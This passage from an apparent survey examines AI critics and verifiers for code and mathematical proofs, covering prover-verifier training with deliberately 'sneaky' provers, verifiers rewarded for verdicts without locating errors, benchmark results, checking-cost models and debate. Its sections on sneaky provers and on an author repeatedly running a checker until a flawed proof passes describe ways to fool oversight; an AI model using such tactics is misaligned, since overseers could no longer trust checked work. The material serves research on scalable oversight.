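1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using equal numbers of each.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning. It earns a high reward when its solution is convincing to the verifier and is correct or incorrect as its role requires.
3. The verifier trains again on a mixture that includes the prover's new solutions, and the next round begins.

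Training aims to approach two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover always writes correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind could write. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a prover and verifier have both properties exactly when they form an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to its scoring rule first and the prover then responds as well as it can. The proof assumes the prover can be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, which isn't true of real models, so training isn't guaranteed to produce either property.

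A sneaky solution contains a deliberate error, but the error is not quite a planted one because nobody knows where it is. Kirchner and colleagues know only that the final answer is wrong. A solution with faulty reasoning and the right answer therefore counts as correct, and the verifier learns to accept it. Models already find such flaws the hardest to catch, as the arguments about programs in *FindTheFlaws* showed.

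The researchers then tested whether solutions that the small verifier could check easily were also easy for people to check. They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

Training against the verifier had the opposite effect. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to check as those from before training, and many more of them were correct. However, the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could avoid this loss of accuracy by solving the problem however works best and then having another model rewrite the solution for the reader.

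The contractors' accuracy on the sneaky solutions started fairly high and fell as training went on. This result deserves less weight because it comes from a pilot study that the researchers describe as potentially flawed. But it fits with GPT-4's piece-by-piece scoring of the solutions. Each still contained a clearly faulty piece, but the rest became increasingly sound, which gave a hurried reader fewer reasons to be suspicious.

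A helpful prover reduces the work of checking by making correct work easier to read. This helps a supervisor who knows that the model is trying to be helpful, but any other supervisor has to rely on the verifier's soundness. The contractors' results suggest that people can become easier to fool as the prover improves.

The verifier did become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against it after each round, and these generally needed more training to succeed in later rounds. The method worked when the verifier's training used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust from round to round. The researchers couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases.

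The researchers also tried a reward that put correctness or incorrectness, depending on the role, ahead of being convincing, and training went less well. They suspect that the two roles developed recognisable styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Any critic trained on planted errors could learn a similar shortcut if the person or model planting the errors leaves traces in the text.

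### Models that plant errors for other models to find

Kirchner and colleagues suggest using sneaky provers to produce training material for critics. The two models could then improve together through self-play, with the prover learning to plant errors that the critic misses and the critic learning to find them. People would not need to write the errors.

The difficulty is knowing that a planted error is an error. A model rewarded whenever the critic accepts its changes could make harmless ones. The known answer prevents this in the primary-school problems, and tests can often prevent it in programs. A written proof has no such check, so somebody would have to confirm that each change breaks the argument. Some of the errors in *FLAWS* turned out to be invalid even though the models that wrote them, unlike a model in self-play, had no incentive to make harmless changes.

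Self-play may also focus on the kinds of error the current critic misses and neglect others. Recchia and colleagues hope that the flawed science solutions their experts wrote cover errors that adversarial training alone would not.

### Later critics and synthetic errors

Some later critics have trained on software-generated errors. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes a critic that judges actions, such as clicking a button, taken by AI agents operating a computer. To test the value of generated errors, the researchers trained two versions of the critic, each on 50,000 correct and 50,000 wrong actions. The researchers' system generated the wrong actions for one version, and a GPT model labelled those for the other. The version trained on generated errors did clearly better.

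But practice on planted errors doesn't necessarily teach a model to notice its own. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), researchers put between one and four errors into 20% of the worked solutions in a training set, and followed each error with a step recognising it and a step correcting it. They trained the model on the recognition and correction steps but not on the errors, so that it wouldn't learn to make mistakes. The method failed to teach the model to correct itself, and more elaborate ways of choosing where to put the errors didn't help.

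The task in that experiment was harder than the one in *OS-Oracle*. A critic receives finished work and instructions to judge it, while a model correcting itself has to interrupt its own reasoning without being asked and recognise errors that may look quite different from the planted ones.

A simple way to train a critic is to reward it for the right verdict. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) uses this method to train a small model to spot answers that misquote a table. The model first imitates a stronger one, then undergoes reinforcement learning with labels that show only whether each answer contains an error. The researchers also trained a version on synthetic data.

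Labels of this kind are easy to produce, but they don't reward the critic for finding the actual error. In *OS-Oracle*, standard reinforcement learning tended to produce critics whose reasoning didn't match their verdicts. Adding a reward for consistency between the two reduced the problem, but a consistent critic can still misidentify the error.

### Checking the critic

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this problem in a verifier for mathematical proofs by training another model to check the verifier's criticisms. The errors occurred naturally in proofs that an earlier DeepSeek model wrote for competition problems. Mathematicians scored each proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed.

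The verifier learned to list the problems in a proof and predict its score. If s is the mathematicians' score and s′ is the verifier's, the reward was

1 − |s′ − s|

This lets a verifier earn the full reward by giving a flawed proof a score of 0, even if the problem it describes doesn't exist. It can therefore be rewarded for detecting that the proof is wrong without localising the error.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians grade a set of the verifier's reports and trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to predict these grades. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that the verifier received less reward for a correct score with invented reasons. The average grade of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy at predicting scores stayed the same.

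The extra training therefore seems to have improved the verifier's explanations but not its detection of errors. But the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it. Some of the rise could come from reports that score higher without being more accurate. Grades from mathematicians who played no part in the training would be more convincing.

The researchers later used the two models to label new proofs automatically:

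1. The verifier analyses a proof several times.
2. Each time it reports a problem, the meta-verifier assesses the report several times, and a majority decides whether the problem is real.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score hold up, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported problem holds up in any of the analyses, the proof counts as correct.
5. The system discards any remaining proofs or sends them to a mathematician.

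In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues checked its labels and say they agreed well with experts' judgments. The fourth step is still a weakness, because if the verifier misses an error every time, the flawed proof counts as correct and the next verifier learns to accept proofs like it. Planted errors don't have this problem, since their labels don't depend on anybody finding them. Adding a few to the new proofs would test whether the labelling procedure catches them.

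Repeated analysis, like adding human reviewers, helps less with the errors that are hardest to find. For the hardest competition problems, the system stopped early only when a proof passed all 64 analyses. If the analyses are independent, all 64 would miss an error about 4% of the time when each has a 5% chance of catching it, and 53% of the time when each has a 1% chance. More analyses won't help if the verifier can't recognise the error.

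Experts who assessed the final proofs found that the system had fully solved 20 of 24 problems from three competitions, including five of the six from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 analyses. When the system didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its own proof. This is good evidence that the verifier is useful for guiding a search, but 24 problems are too few to estimate how often it would accept a flawed proof.

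### Longer and harder work

Most of these critics trained on short texts. The ChatGPT answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged between 300 and 400 tokens, and 95% had no more than about 660, which is probably well under 100 lines of code. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test programs spread over several files or investigate bugs distributed across many lines.

CriticGPT attaches each comment to a passage quoted from the program. This format suits local errors, but it may make other bugs harder to report, such as a missing case, which has no passage to quote, or a conflict between distant parts of the program, which involves several passages.

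Saunders and colleagues provide a little evidence that critics can handle texts longer than those they trained on. Their models trained on passages of up to 2,048 tokens and critiqued passages of up to 3,840 tokens with no noticeable loss of quality. But the longer limit is less than double the shorter one, and a research paper can be many times longer. A better test would be to train a critic on short texts and then have it look for the same kinds of planted error in much longer ones.

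A person may also find it harder to judge the critic's reports on longer work. Anyone who knows Python can confirm the shared-list bug in a minute. If a critic had flagged the altered bidding formula in *FLAWS*, the reader would not have had to search for the error, but would still have had to rerun the matching to confirm it.

On harder problems, critiques didn't significantly help people choose the correct program, even when the programs were short enough to review in one sitting. McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a difficult programming-competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, along with a critique of each. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the correct solution and couldn't run the code.

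This experiment used an early critic without the search procedure, and current models would probably do better. But the explanation McAleese and colleagues suggest doesn't depend on the model. They had to sample ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to such a hard problem, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. They didn't test how many attempts the critic would have needed. If it needed about as many as ChatGPT did, the checking cost ratio for these problems would be close to 1.

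## Whether planted errors stand in for real ones

Experimenters plant errors so that they can count how many a checker misses, but people who rely on the checker need it to find natural errors. A score on planted errors could mislead them. An edit may leave traces, and the checker may notice the tampering rather than the mistake. People may also plant different kinds of errors from the ones they make by accident. Finally, experimenters tend to keep the errors that some checker failed to find, as Xi and colleagues did for *FLAWS*, so the errors they keep may reflect that checker's particular weaknesses.

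The boundedness theorem shows how a planted error can differ from a natural one. Changing "closed" to "open" in the theorem makes step 3 contradict it. A student who believed the theorem held for open intervals would have written a different step 3, perhaps "all the points lie in the interval, so their limit does too". That claim is false, but it contradicts nothing else in the proof. A reader can catch the planted error by comparing two lines, but catching the student's error requires knowing that a limit can fall outside an open interval.

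### Traces of editing

McAleese and colleagues used their tampering classifiers to test whether contractors had left traces of their editing in the programs they altered for CriticGPT. They trained the classifiers on good and bad code and tested them on a balanced mix of altered and unaltered programs. If the edits had an obvious signature, such as a change in coding style, even a small model should have learned to recognise it. But small models did poorly, and performance improved steadily with size.

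This is good evidence against crude traces but weaker evidence against subtle ones, because a larger classifier could be better at either finding bugs or recognising edits. One way to distinguish these would be to have contractors make some harmless edits as well. A classifier that had learned to recognise edits would flag the resulting programs even though the edits added no bugs.

### Planted and natural bugs compared

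McAleese and colleagues compared the planted bugs with natural ones. The natural bugs came from programs in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated low, pointing out a clear problem. Contractors rated the planted bugs as more severe on average. Human-written reviews were less likely to cover all the serious problems in programs with planted bugs, which suggests that those bugs were harder for people to find.

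Every natural bug in the comparison had already been found by somebody, which favours easy bugs, so the comparison doesn't show that planted bugs are harder than natural bugs in general. Suppose that half of all natural bugs are easy, with an 80% chance that a reader finds each one, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. A reader will find 50% of the bugs on average, and 80% of the bugs found will be easy. A second reader tested only on the bugs that the first reader found will find 68% of them on average. These numbers are invented, but any collection of natural errors has this bias if it includes only errors that somebody noticed.

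The difference in difficulty affects the estimate that Mills used in software testing. In the earlier example, testers found 15 of 20 planted bugs and 30 natural ones, which suggested that about ten natural bugs remained. With the same result, only about three would remain if natural bugs were easier to find than planted ones and the testers had found 90% of them, but 30 would remain if natural bugs were harder to find and the testers had found half.

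Planted errors may be more reliable for ranking checkers than for estimating how many errors remain. All the versions of CriticGPT that McAleese and colleagues compared did better than a ChatGPT model with a similar amount of training, on both planted and natural bugs. But CriticGPT without its search procedure beat the production version of ChatGPT on planted bugs and not always on natural ones.

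A high score on planted errors is probably least informative when the critic was trained on errors from the same source, as CriticGPT was. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their planted bugs differ considerably from the mistakes models make naturally.

### Steps without enough justification

Experts can avoid the bias towards errors that somebody has noticed by checking everything in a set of texts. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this with answers to recent olympiad problems in *Hard2Verify*, partly because they doubted that inserted errors resemble natural ones. They collected 200 answers from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, most of them to problems that ask for a proof or another open-ended solution. Annotators, most of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent more than 500 hours labelling all 1,860 steps.

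A step counted as flawed if it was wrong, lacked enough justification or depended on an earlier flawed step. By this standard, 42% of the steps were flawed, and only 42 of the 200 answers were correct throughout. Pandit and colleagues then tested 29 verifiers, including general-purpose language models and smaller models trained to score individual steps. The following table gives results for some of the general-purpose models:

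| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Flawed steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 97% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

All of these verifiers accepted most correct steps. The main difference was that the weaker ones also accepted most flawed steps. A test with only correct steps would have ranked Llama 3.3 70B above GPT-5.

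Pandit and colleagues read some of Seed-OSS-36B's verdicts and found that it often accepted claims with incomplete support. In one answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point and then treated them as equal everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 divided a proof into cases and left one out, and Seed-OSS-36B accepted that proof too.

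Experimenters rarely plant under-justified steps, because it is easier to make a true line false than to write a plausible argument that doesn't quite establish its conclusion. A test made by changing "=" to "≠" would therefore be weak evidence of how a verifier handles an under-justified step.

Detection was also much better than localisation. GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed answers when it labelled each step, but when the researchers asked it directly for the first faulty step, it named the right one in only 63%. Some of this gap came from the way they asked, since GPT-5 located errors better when it labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected.

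How hard a natural error is to catch depends on which model made it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share of flawed steps in answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest to catch. But in *FLAWS*, Gemini 2.5 Pro's planted errors were easier than GPT-5's for every model. The subjects differ, and the *FLAWS* filter affected the two models' errors unequally, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that a model's skill at writing subtle errors on request poorly predicts how subtle its accidental ones are.

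### Verifiers that repeat or repair the error

Newer models do better on olympiad proofs, though their weaknesses are similar. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* tested six models on AI-written proofs that human experts had graded. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the small models' miss rate on flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher than the leading models', but their false-alarm rate was only 1.1 points higher.

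The researchers identified two common ways in which models miss an error. Sometimes a model restates the flawed reasoning and declares it valid. In one case, gpt-oss-120B accepted a proof that combined inequalities in an invalid way. At other times a model fills in a missing argument and accepts the proof as if it had included that argument, as happened with a proof that left out some cases.

Silent repair could affect planted errors more than natural ones. A proof with one altered line is otherwise sound, so the repair is short. A natural error may have no easy repair because the author's whole approach was wrong.

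To find out whether gpt-oss-120B could find the errors it had missed, the researchers had an AI agent search for better prompts. The agent produced 12, each telling the model to check in a different way. One tells it to look for counterexamples to every stated lemma. Another, because the model tends to repair proofs, asks it what would have to change to make the proof correct and tells it to treat any necessary change as an error.

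The model found the actual error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs with at least one of the 12 prompts, but in only 108 with the strictest prompt alone. This suggests that the model often had the knowledge to find an error but didn't apply it, much like the code reviewers who overlooked security flaws until someone told them to look for security problems.

The figure of 137 is probably optimistic, because the agent developed the prompts on the same 140 proofs. The datasets also didn't include the errors' locations, so GPT-5 Mini labelled them using reference solutions and grading rubrics, and the researchers checked only 15 of its labels. With planted errors, the researchers would already have known the locations.

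The first set of prompts had a low miss rate only if its many false alarms were ignored. The worst of the 12 prompts rejected 37.3% of correct proofs, so rejecting a proof whenever any prompt objects would reject at least that many. The researchers therefore developed a second set of prompts for a voting system, which makes 12 calls to the model and accepts a proof if at least eight approve. With gpt-oss-120B, this system missed 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones on a larger set of 1,000 proofs.

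### Advanced mathematics

Sets of natural errors can differ from each other as much as they differ from planted errors. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, for which experts had written verdicts and explanations. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 94% of the valid proofs and rejected 49% of the flawed ones. Its balanced accuracy was about 72%, roughly 16 percentage points below its average on the olympiad proofs.

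The mathematics was more advanced, but the selection of proofs also matters. Kong and colleagues had another model check each proof several times and kept the plausible proofs that received mixed verdicts. This resembles the *FLAWS* filter, except that the errors are natural. A test that uses natural errors can therefore still depend on the weaknesses of a particular checker.

The labels were also strict. A proof counted as flawed even if its only error was easy to fix, such as a slip in notation. Some misses on this test would therefore do little harm in practice.

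OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest balanced accuracy, about 76%, accepting 78.9% of valid proofs and rejecting 73.3% of flawed ones. Nearly all of its false alarms came from treating conventional omissions or harmless choices of notation as serious errors. Claude Opus 4.8 was too lenient, accepting 96.4% of valid proofs but rejecting only 37.9% of flawed ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

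Natural proofs are often ambiguous, and a verifier has to decide which gaps matter. Kong and colleagues describe one proof meant to show that the circle is the shortest curve enclosing a given area. It showed that a shortest curve would have to be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. Similar reasoning would "prove" that 1 is the largest whole number, since every larger number is smaller than its own square and so can't be the largest. A planted error avoids some of the ambiguity of natural proofs, because the experimenter can choose one that clearly breaks the argument.

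One proof contained a harmless slip about signs four steps before a serious gap. A verifier that stopped at the first error would have reported the slip and missed the gap. Kong and colleagues found that AI-written proofs often contain minor slips before the error that invalidates them, so they had experts mark both. A test with one planted error in an otherwise sound text doesn't require a checker to tell serious errors from trivial ones.

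Kong and colleagues also had a model compare each verifier's explanation with the experts' notes. Correctly rejecting a flawed proof earned 0.5 points if the explanation missed the main error and up to 1 point otherwise. GPT-5.5 averaged about 0.75 points per correct rejection, so its explanations could have missed the main error in up to half of these cases.

They then classified the errors in proofs that GPT-5.5 wrote and in flawed proofs by various models that it accepted:

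| Type of error | In its own failed proofs | In flawed proofs it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong aim or misread problem | 41 (44%) | 11 (10%) |
| Unsupported premise or misused theorem | 12 (13%) | 1 (1%) |
| Faulty reasoning | 26 (28%) | 74 (66%) |
| Incomplete argument or wrong reference | 2 (2%) | 25 (22%) |
| Other | 13 (14%) | 1 (1%) |

GPT-5.5 rarely wrote an incomplete argument but often accepted one. These results are not directly comparable, because how often it accepted one also depends on which errors the other models made. Still, an experimenter who planted errors that imitate GPT-5.5's own mistakes would probably get a misleading idea of which errors it misses.

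On a set of doctoral-level problems that tested both proving and verifying, models that were better at proving theorems tended to reject more of the flawed proofs. The rank correlation across the 11 models was 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Overall verification scores were only weakly related to proving ability, because some of the best provers also rejected many valid proofs.

The same research used a method that could combine the advantages of planted and natural errors. Kong and colleagues needed more correct proofs to train their own verifier, so they had models repair flawed ones using the experts' suggestions. Other models checked the repairs, and about 1,200 passed. This reverses the usual planting procedure, because the error is natural and editing produces the correct version.

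The researchers tested their verifier on 94 proofs that it hadn't trained on. After they added the repaired proofs, the share of valid proofs it accepted rose from 56.8% to 81.4%, while the share of flawed proofs it rejected fell only from 79.8% to 77.0%. Such pairs could also make a good test if experts confirmed the repairs and traces of editing didn't reveal which version was correct.

### Errors in published papers

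The errors in published papers are natural, but researchers can study only the ones someone has found and reported. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected such errors for *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* from withdrawal notices and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. From thousands of reports, they kept 91 errors in 83 recent papers. In each case, the paper's authors had acknowledged the error and a reader could find it from the paper alone.

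Of the ten models tested, OpenAI's o3 did best. It found 21.1% of the known errors, and 6.1% of its reports matched one. A reader would have to go through about 16 reports for each known error, compared with about 22 passages per planted error for GPT-5 in *FLAWS*. The two tests count reports differently, and newer models may well do better than o3, which dates from April 2025. But models clearly produce long lists of suspected errors when the errors are real, too.

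The 6.1% figure may be somewhat too low, because any report that didn't match a known error counted as a false alarm. Son and colleagues asked experts to examine some of the models' output, and think it unlikely that many of these reports identified real errors.

The errors Son and colleagues used differ sharply in kind from those in *FLAWS*, where faulty assumptions made up about half. Son and colleagues had 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images, 18 mismatches between data in different parts of a paper and nine errors of other types. They limited the number of image problems, which would otherwise have been higher. Models that plant errors by rewriting text will not produce duplicated images.

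The kind of error tested affects the results a great deal. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations or proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1 did far worse on the equations and proofs but found 44.4% of the duplicated images. A test made only of altered text would not have revealed o3's weakness with images.

The variation also limits how much repeated attempts help. On average, o3 found 18.4% of the errors in a single attempt. If every error had been equally easy to find and the attempts were independent, o3 would have found 56% of them in four attempts. It found 37.8%, which suggests that some errors were much harder to find than others.

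### Findings that hold for both kinds of error

Several findings from planted errors also appear with natural ones. Models often reject a flawed text without identifying what is wrong with it. They also have trouble noticing missing material, whether an experimenter has deleted a passage from a psychology paper or a model has left a case out of its own proof. A checker that finds more errors also tends to raise more false alarms, and instructions can shift the balance between the two considerably.

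Training a critic on planted bugs also seems to help with natural ones, judging by the CriticGPT experiments.

The evidence about human readers rests much more heavily on planted errors. In such experiments, BMJ reviewers missed about 70% of major errors, and telling code reviewers to look for security problems had a large effect. Reviewers who miss that many planted errors probably miss many natural ones too. The percentage could easily be different for natural errors, though, because the researchers in the BMJ study chose which errors to insert and put 14 into each paper.

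The same caution applies to models' scores on whole papers. GPT-5 located 39.1% of the errors in *FLAWS*, but those were only the errors that survived the filter. The score doesn't measure what share of the natural errors in a submitted paper GPT-5 would find, and no collection of known natural errors can be used to measure that either.

### Errors that an author wants to pass

Tests with planted or natural errors don't measure how well a checker does against a capable author who wants an error to go unnoticed. Natural errors come from people and models that were trying to be right. Those who plant errors usually want them to be subtle, but most have little time for each one and can change only part of someone else's text. A dishonest author could design the whole argument around the error so that no line contradicts it, and place the error where it would be hardest to confirm.

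Some experiments come closer to this. CriticGPT's contractors tried to write bugs that a critic would sometimes miss. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model for fooling a verifier, but they used only primary-school mathematics and a verifier much smaller than the model.

An average miss rate can be very misleading when the author chooses the error. GPT-5.5 accepted 26.7% of the flawed proofs in the test by Kong and colleagues. If an author can privately run the same checker on a series of flawed proofs, each with that chance of passing, the author will need fewer than four attempts on average to find one that it accepts. The 12 combined prompts missed only three of 140 errors, but at that rate the author would still need only about 47 attempts on average, which is not many for an AI system that can write a new proof in minutes.

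## When theory says checking is cheap and when it does not

In theory, the work of checking a text depends mainly on how much of it the checker has to consider at once. If the checker can judge each step from the problem and the earlier steps, doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the work of both checking and writing, so the ratio between the two stays the same however long the text gets. This reasoning fails when an error lies in how distant parts fit together, or when nobody can tell which step is false.

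### The cost of checking every step

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, calculate the cost for a model that solves a problem in n steps, each building on the one before. The model gets each step wrong with probability e, and an undetected error ruins everything after it. A checker judges each step as soon as the model has written it, and the model tries again after a rejection. If writing a step costs 1, checking it costs c and the checker never errs, the expected total cost is

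n(1 + c) ÷ (1 − e)

If writing a step takes 1 unit of work and checking it takes c, each attempt takes 1 + c units. With an error rate of e, a step needs 1/(1 − e) attempts on average. For 100 steps, with c = 0.2 and e = 5%, the total is about 126 units, or 26% more than writing 100 steps once. Without any checks, the model would get all 100 steps right 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰). It would need about 169 complete attempts on average to produce one correct solution, or 16,900 units of work, even if recognising a correct solution took no work.

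This formula includes the work of writing. Checking 100 finished steps takes only 20 units of work, so the checking cost ratio is 20/126, or about 0.16. The ratio would be the same for 1,000 steps.

Real checkers make mistakes, and Zhao and colleagues cover this case too. Suppose that the checker misses a wrong step 20% of the time and rejects a correct one 2% of the time, and that the model keeps a step only if it passes every check. For the same 100-step problem, their formulas give:

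| Checks per step | Accepted steps that are wrong | Chance that the whole solution is right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.6% | 100 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 34% | 128 |
| 2 | 0.22% | 80% | 153 |
| 3 | 0.04% | 96% | 179 |

Three imperfect checks per step therefore do nearly as well as a perfect checker, with less than twice the work of writing the solution once. But the calculation assumes that every error is equally hard to find and that the checks are independent.

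Suppose instead that the checker can never detect a tenth of the errors and misses 11% of the others. It still misses 20% overall, and one check per step still gives a 34% chance of a correct solution. But with three checks per step, the chance is only 57% instead of 96%, and further checks don't raise it.

Zhao and colleagues tested parts of the model with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic. They predicted that Astra would complete 45% of the chains correctly without checks, and it completed 51 of 100. But its error rate varied sharply across a chain, so a single value of e doesn't describe it well. A check also took 0.874 times as much work as a step, far more than the 0.2 assumed above.

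A checker could save work by checking several steps at a time and having the model redo the whole block after a rejection. If checking a block takes the same work regardless of its length, the best length is roughly √(c/e) steps, where c is the work of one check relative to writing one step and e is the chance of an error in each step. With c = 1 and e = 1%, that is about ten steps. But if the work of a check grows in proportion to the block's length, checking every step is best. Larger blocks therefore make sense only when one quick test covers all their steps, such as running a program to see whether its output is right.

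### Learning to check steps

The cost model assumes a checker is available. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies how a program could learn to check steps and how many mistakes it would make while learning.

The learner starts with a set of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect. It either accepts each solution it receives or names the first faulty step, and then an expert reveals the correct verdict. The results hold for any sequence of solutions, including one that an adversary chooses after seeing the learner's earlier verdicts.

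A learner can use the simple strategy of following the majority of the candidates that have been right so far. Every mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so a learner with a million candidates makes at most 19 mistakes. A learner that must never miss an error has a much harder task, because it has to reject a step whenever any remaining candidate rejects it, and each false alarm may eliminate only one candidate.

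In the worst case, only one possible solution is wrong, and each of the million candidates rejects a single, different solution. A learner that must never accept a wrong solution has to reject every solution that any remaining candidate rejects, and may raise 999,999 false alarms. If it is allowed to miss one error, it can accept everything until the wrong solution appears, and makes only one mistake.

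Other sets of candidates are harder to learn. For a million candidates, the general bound that Balcan and colleagues give works out as follows:

| Misses allowed | Upper limit on misses and false alarms combined |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| 18 or more | 19 |

These are worst cases, and some kinds of verifier can learn never to miss an error with far fewer false alarms. Still, insisting on no misses can lead to an extremely large number of false alarms, and allowing even one miss can prevent most of them.

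Balcan and colleagues also prove that a learned verifier can greatly improve a weak model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of writing a correct next step when all previous steps are right. Its chance of completing 20 steps unaided is one in 10²⁰. With a perfect verifier and independent attempts, it needs an average of ten attempts per step, or 200 in total. If it were limited to 73 attempts per step, it would still finish 99% of the time.

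If the model reaches the limit, the system gives no answer. False alarms mostly lead to extra attempts or unanswered problems, while the chance of a wrong answer depends on how often the verifier misses errors.

However, the verifier has to learn from solutions that the model writes in response to the verifier's own verdicts. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that, after a false alarm, starts proposing an error it would otherwise almost never make. A perfect verifier raises no false alarms, so a verifier trained only on records of a perfect one would see almost no examples of that error and would be unprepared to catch it.

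These theorems concern the number of mistakes, not the effort of checking. A verifier may use the whole text up to the current step without the extra work being counted, and an expert has to locate the first error during training. Valid steps also need not make progress towards the answer, as Balcan and colleagues point out, so a proof could consist entirely of valid steps and never reach the theorem.

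### Random spot checks

Checking a formal proof can take far less work than reading every step. A probabilistically checkable proof is one rewritten so that a checker can test it by reading a few symbols at random. The PCP theorem, proved in the early 1990s, shows that any formal proof can be rewritten this way without becoming unmanageably long, and that the number of symbols each test reads doesn't grow with the proof's length. A correct proof always passes the test. If the statement is false, any supposed proof of it fails at least half the time, so the chance that 20 independent tests all miss the problem is less than one in a million.

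This works because the rewriting spreads any error across the whole text. For example, suppose we take a string of bits, such as 101, and for every possible selection of its bits, we record whether the selection contains an odd number of 1s. Changing one bit of the string changes the entry for every selection that includes that bit, which is half of them. Someone who compares one random entry with the correct one will therefore notice the change half the time, even if the string has a million bits.

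This encoding doubles in length with every added bit, so the full theorem needs more compact ones. It also needs a way to test whether the text is a valid encoding.

In ordinary prose, an error stays in one place. One false step in a 200-step proof leaves the wording of the other 199 unchanged, so checking ten steps at random finds it only 5% of the time. Finding it 95% of the time takes 190 checks, just ten fewer than checking every step.

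One cannot encode the prose directly either, because the theorem applies to formal proofs, in which exact rules determine whether each step is valid. Somebody would first have to translate the whole argument into a formal language, which can take a lot of work, and the translator might repair the error without noticing. A failed test would also show that something was wrong without identifying which step of the original argument to correct.

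Spot checks work on arguments whose conclusions can hold despite a few errors. Suppose the conclusion of a 200-step argument fails only if at least 20 steps are wrong. If it does fail, checking 28 different steps at random will find at least one wrong step about 96% of the time.

### Errors outside any single step

The theoretical model assumes that every check takes the same amount of work, which is unrealistic for global errors. A text with 200 steps needs 200 local checks, but it has 19,900 pairs of steps that might contradict each other. If checking a step or a pair takes a fifth as much work as writing a step, the local checks take as much work as writing 40 steps, and the pairwise checks take as much as writing 3,980. At that ratio, checking every pair takes more work than writing the text whenever the text has more than 11 steps.

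A sensible reader follows the citations between steps rather than comparing every pair. If each of 200 steps cites at most three earlier ones, there are at most 600 connections to check, and this number grows in proportion to the number of steps. Rewriting a proof so that every part lists its premises, as Barkallah and colleagues did, makes these connections explicit. But two passages can conflict without either citing the other, and a reader who only follows citations will miss such conflicts.

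A missing case is even harder to find, because there may be no pair of steps to compare. In the earlier example about whole numbers, the checker has to list the possible cases independently to notice that the proof omits zero.

In some proofs, working out the possible cases is most of the work. If it took 60% of the effort of writing the proof and the checker has to repeat it, while the rest takes a fifth as much effort to check as to write, then checking takes 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.68 times as much effort as writing. The author could add a line saying that the cases are exhaustive, which would make a missing case a local error in a formal sense, but checking that line would still take the same work.

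### How debate could make checking cheaper

A judge might avoid most of this work if someone else pointed to the error. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Their central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose that Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are really 78,498. The debate would go as follows:

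1. Alice states how many of the primes are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. At least one of these numbers must be wrong if they add up to her total.
2. Bob names a half with a wrong number.
3. Alice splits that half in two, and Bob again chooses the wrong part.
4. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

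The judge does some addition and tests one number instead of a million. Doubling the range adds only one round, so the judge's work grows much more slowly than the length of the calculation.

Irving and colleagues prove that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE. This very large class contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take impossibly long. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half to choose.

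### Obfuscated arguments

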